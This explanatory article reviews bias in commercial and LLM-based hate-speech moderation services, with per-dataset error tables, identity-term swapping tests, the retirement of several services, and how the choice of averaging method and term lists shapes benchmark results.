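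Hartmann and colleagues used both real posts and swapped names to test five moderation services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective. They sent the services about five million queries between March and August 2024.

They used four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. SBIC, a collection of posts about social stereotypes, and ToxiGen, a largely machine-generated set, contain more implicit hate. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

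| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

OpenAI's 33% for ToxiGen is probably a mistake, because the accuracy that the paper reports for it implies a miss rate of about 54%.

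Results depend as much on the dataset as on the service. Perspective flagged 3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments but 42% of those in HateXplain. HateXplain selected posts with a list of hate terms, so even its harmless posts often contain such words. Hartmann and colleagues kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all labellers agreed, which removed the hardest cases. Jigsaw also labelled Civil Comments under the same rules it used for Perspective, which gives Perspective an advantage on that dataset.

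They compared groups using pinned AUC, an older measure from Dixon and colleagues. It is the AUC calculated on a set of posts, half about the group and half drawn from the whole dataset. The table gives the average for the five services.

| Group | Civil Comments | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Latino people | 83% | 72% |
| Asian people | 81% | 78% |
| Women | 80% | 81% |
| Jews | 77% | 71% |
| Disabled people | 77% | 73% |
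| Muslims | 74% | 71% |
| Black people | 74% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 73% | 67% |

LGBTQIA+ people have the lowest average in both datasets. The paper's text describes moderation of posts about Black people as the second most accurate, but these averages don't support that.

Averages also hide some extreme results for individual services. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews as toxic. Since 200 of the texts were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185.

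### How far the services relied on names

To test how swapping identity terms changes hate scores, Hartmann and colleagues paired each of 34 terms for marginalised groups with a term for a dominant group, such as white people. They swapped the paired terms in sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and in posts from HateXplain, then compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score for every service and in both sets of sentences. The increase averaged 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1 for "gay", but only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people usually got slightly lower scores than "white".

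The result for a group depends heavily on which of its names a test includes. Hartmann and colleagues also had no template results for disabled people. They say the templates contain no examples, but the original set includes "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Their own 34 terms probably didn't include these words. A group can be left out of a test because two word lists use different terms for it.

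They also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by hiding words and measuring the change in score. Identity terms were often among the strongest contributors to false positives. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 contributors on ToxiGen were identity terms.

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives. The share that were neutral sentences, apparently flagged just because they named a group, ranged from 6% for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft. Another 9% to 35% were descriptive statements, which often contained identity terms too. Other errors involved slurs, counter-speech and dialects. The researchers judged 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all.

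The services also missed hate that used no familiar name for its target. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses that the researchers read, and indirect or unusual names for the target accounted for another 8% to 15%.

A detector could learn this behaviour from HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing the neutral terms used in the swapping test were labelled hateful.

### Which services have changed

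The results apply to the services as they were in mid-2024, and three of the five have since changed or are about to close. Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers users no help moving to another tool.

OpenAI introduced a new moderation model based on GPT-4o about a month after the tests ended (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). It shut down the older text models in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

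Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service has a built-in term list, while its replacement uses language models and lets customers add their own terms. Amazon has closed three Comprehend features to new customers, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* does not list toxicity detection as one of them.

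OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the current model, though newer, may still be biased towards some demographic attributes. The document gives accuracy for each category of harm but not for each demographic group, so customers can't tell from it which groups are affected.

The document also describes OpenAI's remedy, which was to generate sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The subject was either a group, which made the example hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from about 42% to 55%.

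This teaches a model that "black" alone isn't a sign of hate. But in the examples OpenAI describes, every sentence about a group is hateful, so these examples could also strengthen the link between groups and hate. Dixon and colleagues' method addresses the false positives more directly by adding harmless sentences about the group.

### Language models as moderators

A general language model with a moderation prompt doesn't depend on one labelled dataset, but particular words and topics can still affect its decisions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven models on 30,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of comments with offensive words than of comments without them. Larger models generally made fewer such errors than smaller ones from the same families.

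About half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive words, but across the study's three datasets, harmless comments without such words outnumbered those with them by more than five to one. The false positive rate must therefore have been much higher for comments with offensive words.

Wang and colleagues then looked for topics that might explain the remaining errors. They prompted three models to describe who might have written a comment and in what situation, then compared the descriptions for wrongly flagged and correctly passed comments. The descriptions mentioned debate, conspiracy and politics more often for wrongly flagged comments. In a separate experiment, adding a topic cue before a comment changed how often the models flagged it, which is better evidence that topics affect the decision.

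Their results for social groups are harder to interpret, because a generated scenario is only indirect evidence of bias. The models generated scenarios involving women more often than men, and slightly underemphasized race. More direct tests would be to swap one group's name for another's in the same comment, or to score each group separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for Llama Guard 3. OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for two of the three models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

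### Tests of what language models write

Other benchmarks measure how a language model writes about groups, and the choice of words or pages also determines which groups they cover. HolisticBias, a 2022 test from Meta, combines template sentences with nearly 600 descriptions of people in 13 categories, such as age, disability and religion. BOLD, which Amazon researchers released in 2021, gives a model the opening words of sentences from Wikipedia and scores how it continues them. Its gender prompts come from articles about American actors and actresses, so they cover only two genders, one profession and one country.

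BOLD's five subject areas also differ greatly in size. Religion has 639 of the 23,679 prompts, or 2.7%, while professions have 10,195. Suppose a model writes something hostile for 10% of the religion prompts and 1% of all the others. Its overall rate is 1.2% if every prompt counts equally, but 2.8% if every subject area does.

A test of this kind also needs a way to score the model's text, and researchers have often used Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data in 29. If Perspective gives high scores to harmless sentences about gay people, the filter removes some of those sentences. When the same tool is then used to evaluate the finished model, the model gets a worse result for writing such sentences.

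Changes to Perspective have also affected published rankings. The review describes an experiment in which other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the order of the 37 language models in one public ranking changed. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat such a check on new text, but the review provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

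### How the number of terms changes an average

The 50 terms in Dixon and colleagues' templates are also unevenly divided among categories. The table groups them by category and shows how many in each are among the 20 lowest-scoring terms that Borkan and colleagues list. The last column gives the average BPSN AUC of those terms for Perspective's first version.

| Category | Terms | Among the 20 lowest | Average BPSN AUC |
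|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | 17 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Sexual orientation | 9 | 9 | 0.843 |
| Religion | 8 | 0 | – |
| Age | 8 | 0 | – |
| Gender | 5 | 5 | 0.984 |
| Disability | 3 | 0 | – |

The average for all 20 terms is 0.925. But "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian" name much the same group, as do "trans" and "transgender". If the 20 terms are merged into 11 equally weighted groups, the average rises to 0.951, because the group Perspective handled worst had three terms on the list and now counts only once. If a team instead added 30 terms that the detector handled perfectly to the original 20 and weighted all 50 equally, the average would rise to 0.97 without any change in the detector.

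In Civil Comments, the imbalance is in the number of comments.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Straight people | 1,291 | 22.8% |

Women and men account for 87% of these mentions. The average toxic share is 15.9% if every mention counts equally and 20.2% if every group counts equally. If a detector did worse on the smaller groups, its average error rates would also be higher when every group counts equally.

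Equal weights are usually easier to defend than weights that depend on how many names a team thought of or how many comments a search returned. But they can still hide one very low score. Jigsaw's competition used a different kind of average, which gives low scores more influence. If *N* groups have the scores *m₁* to *m_N*, the formula is

overall score = [ (1 / *N*) Σ *mᵢ*⁻⁵ ]^(−1/5)

For the 11 groups above, it gives 0.82 instead of 0.951, because the average for gay and lesbian people is only 0.56. Anyone who reports one overall figure for a benchmark should therefore state which kind of average they used and how many terms each group has.
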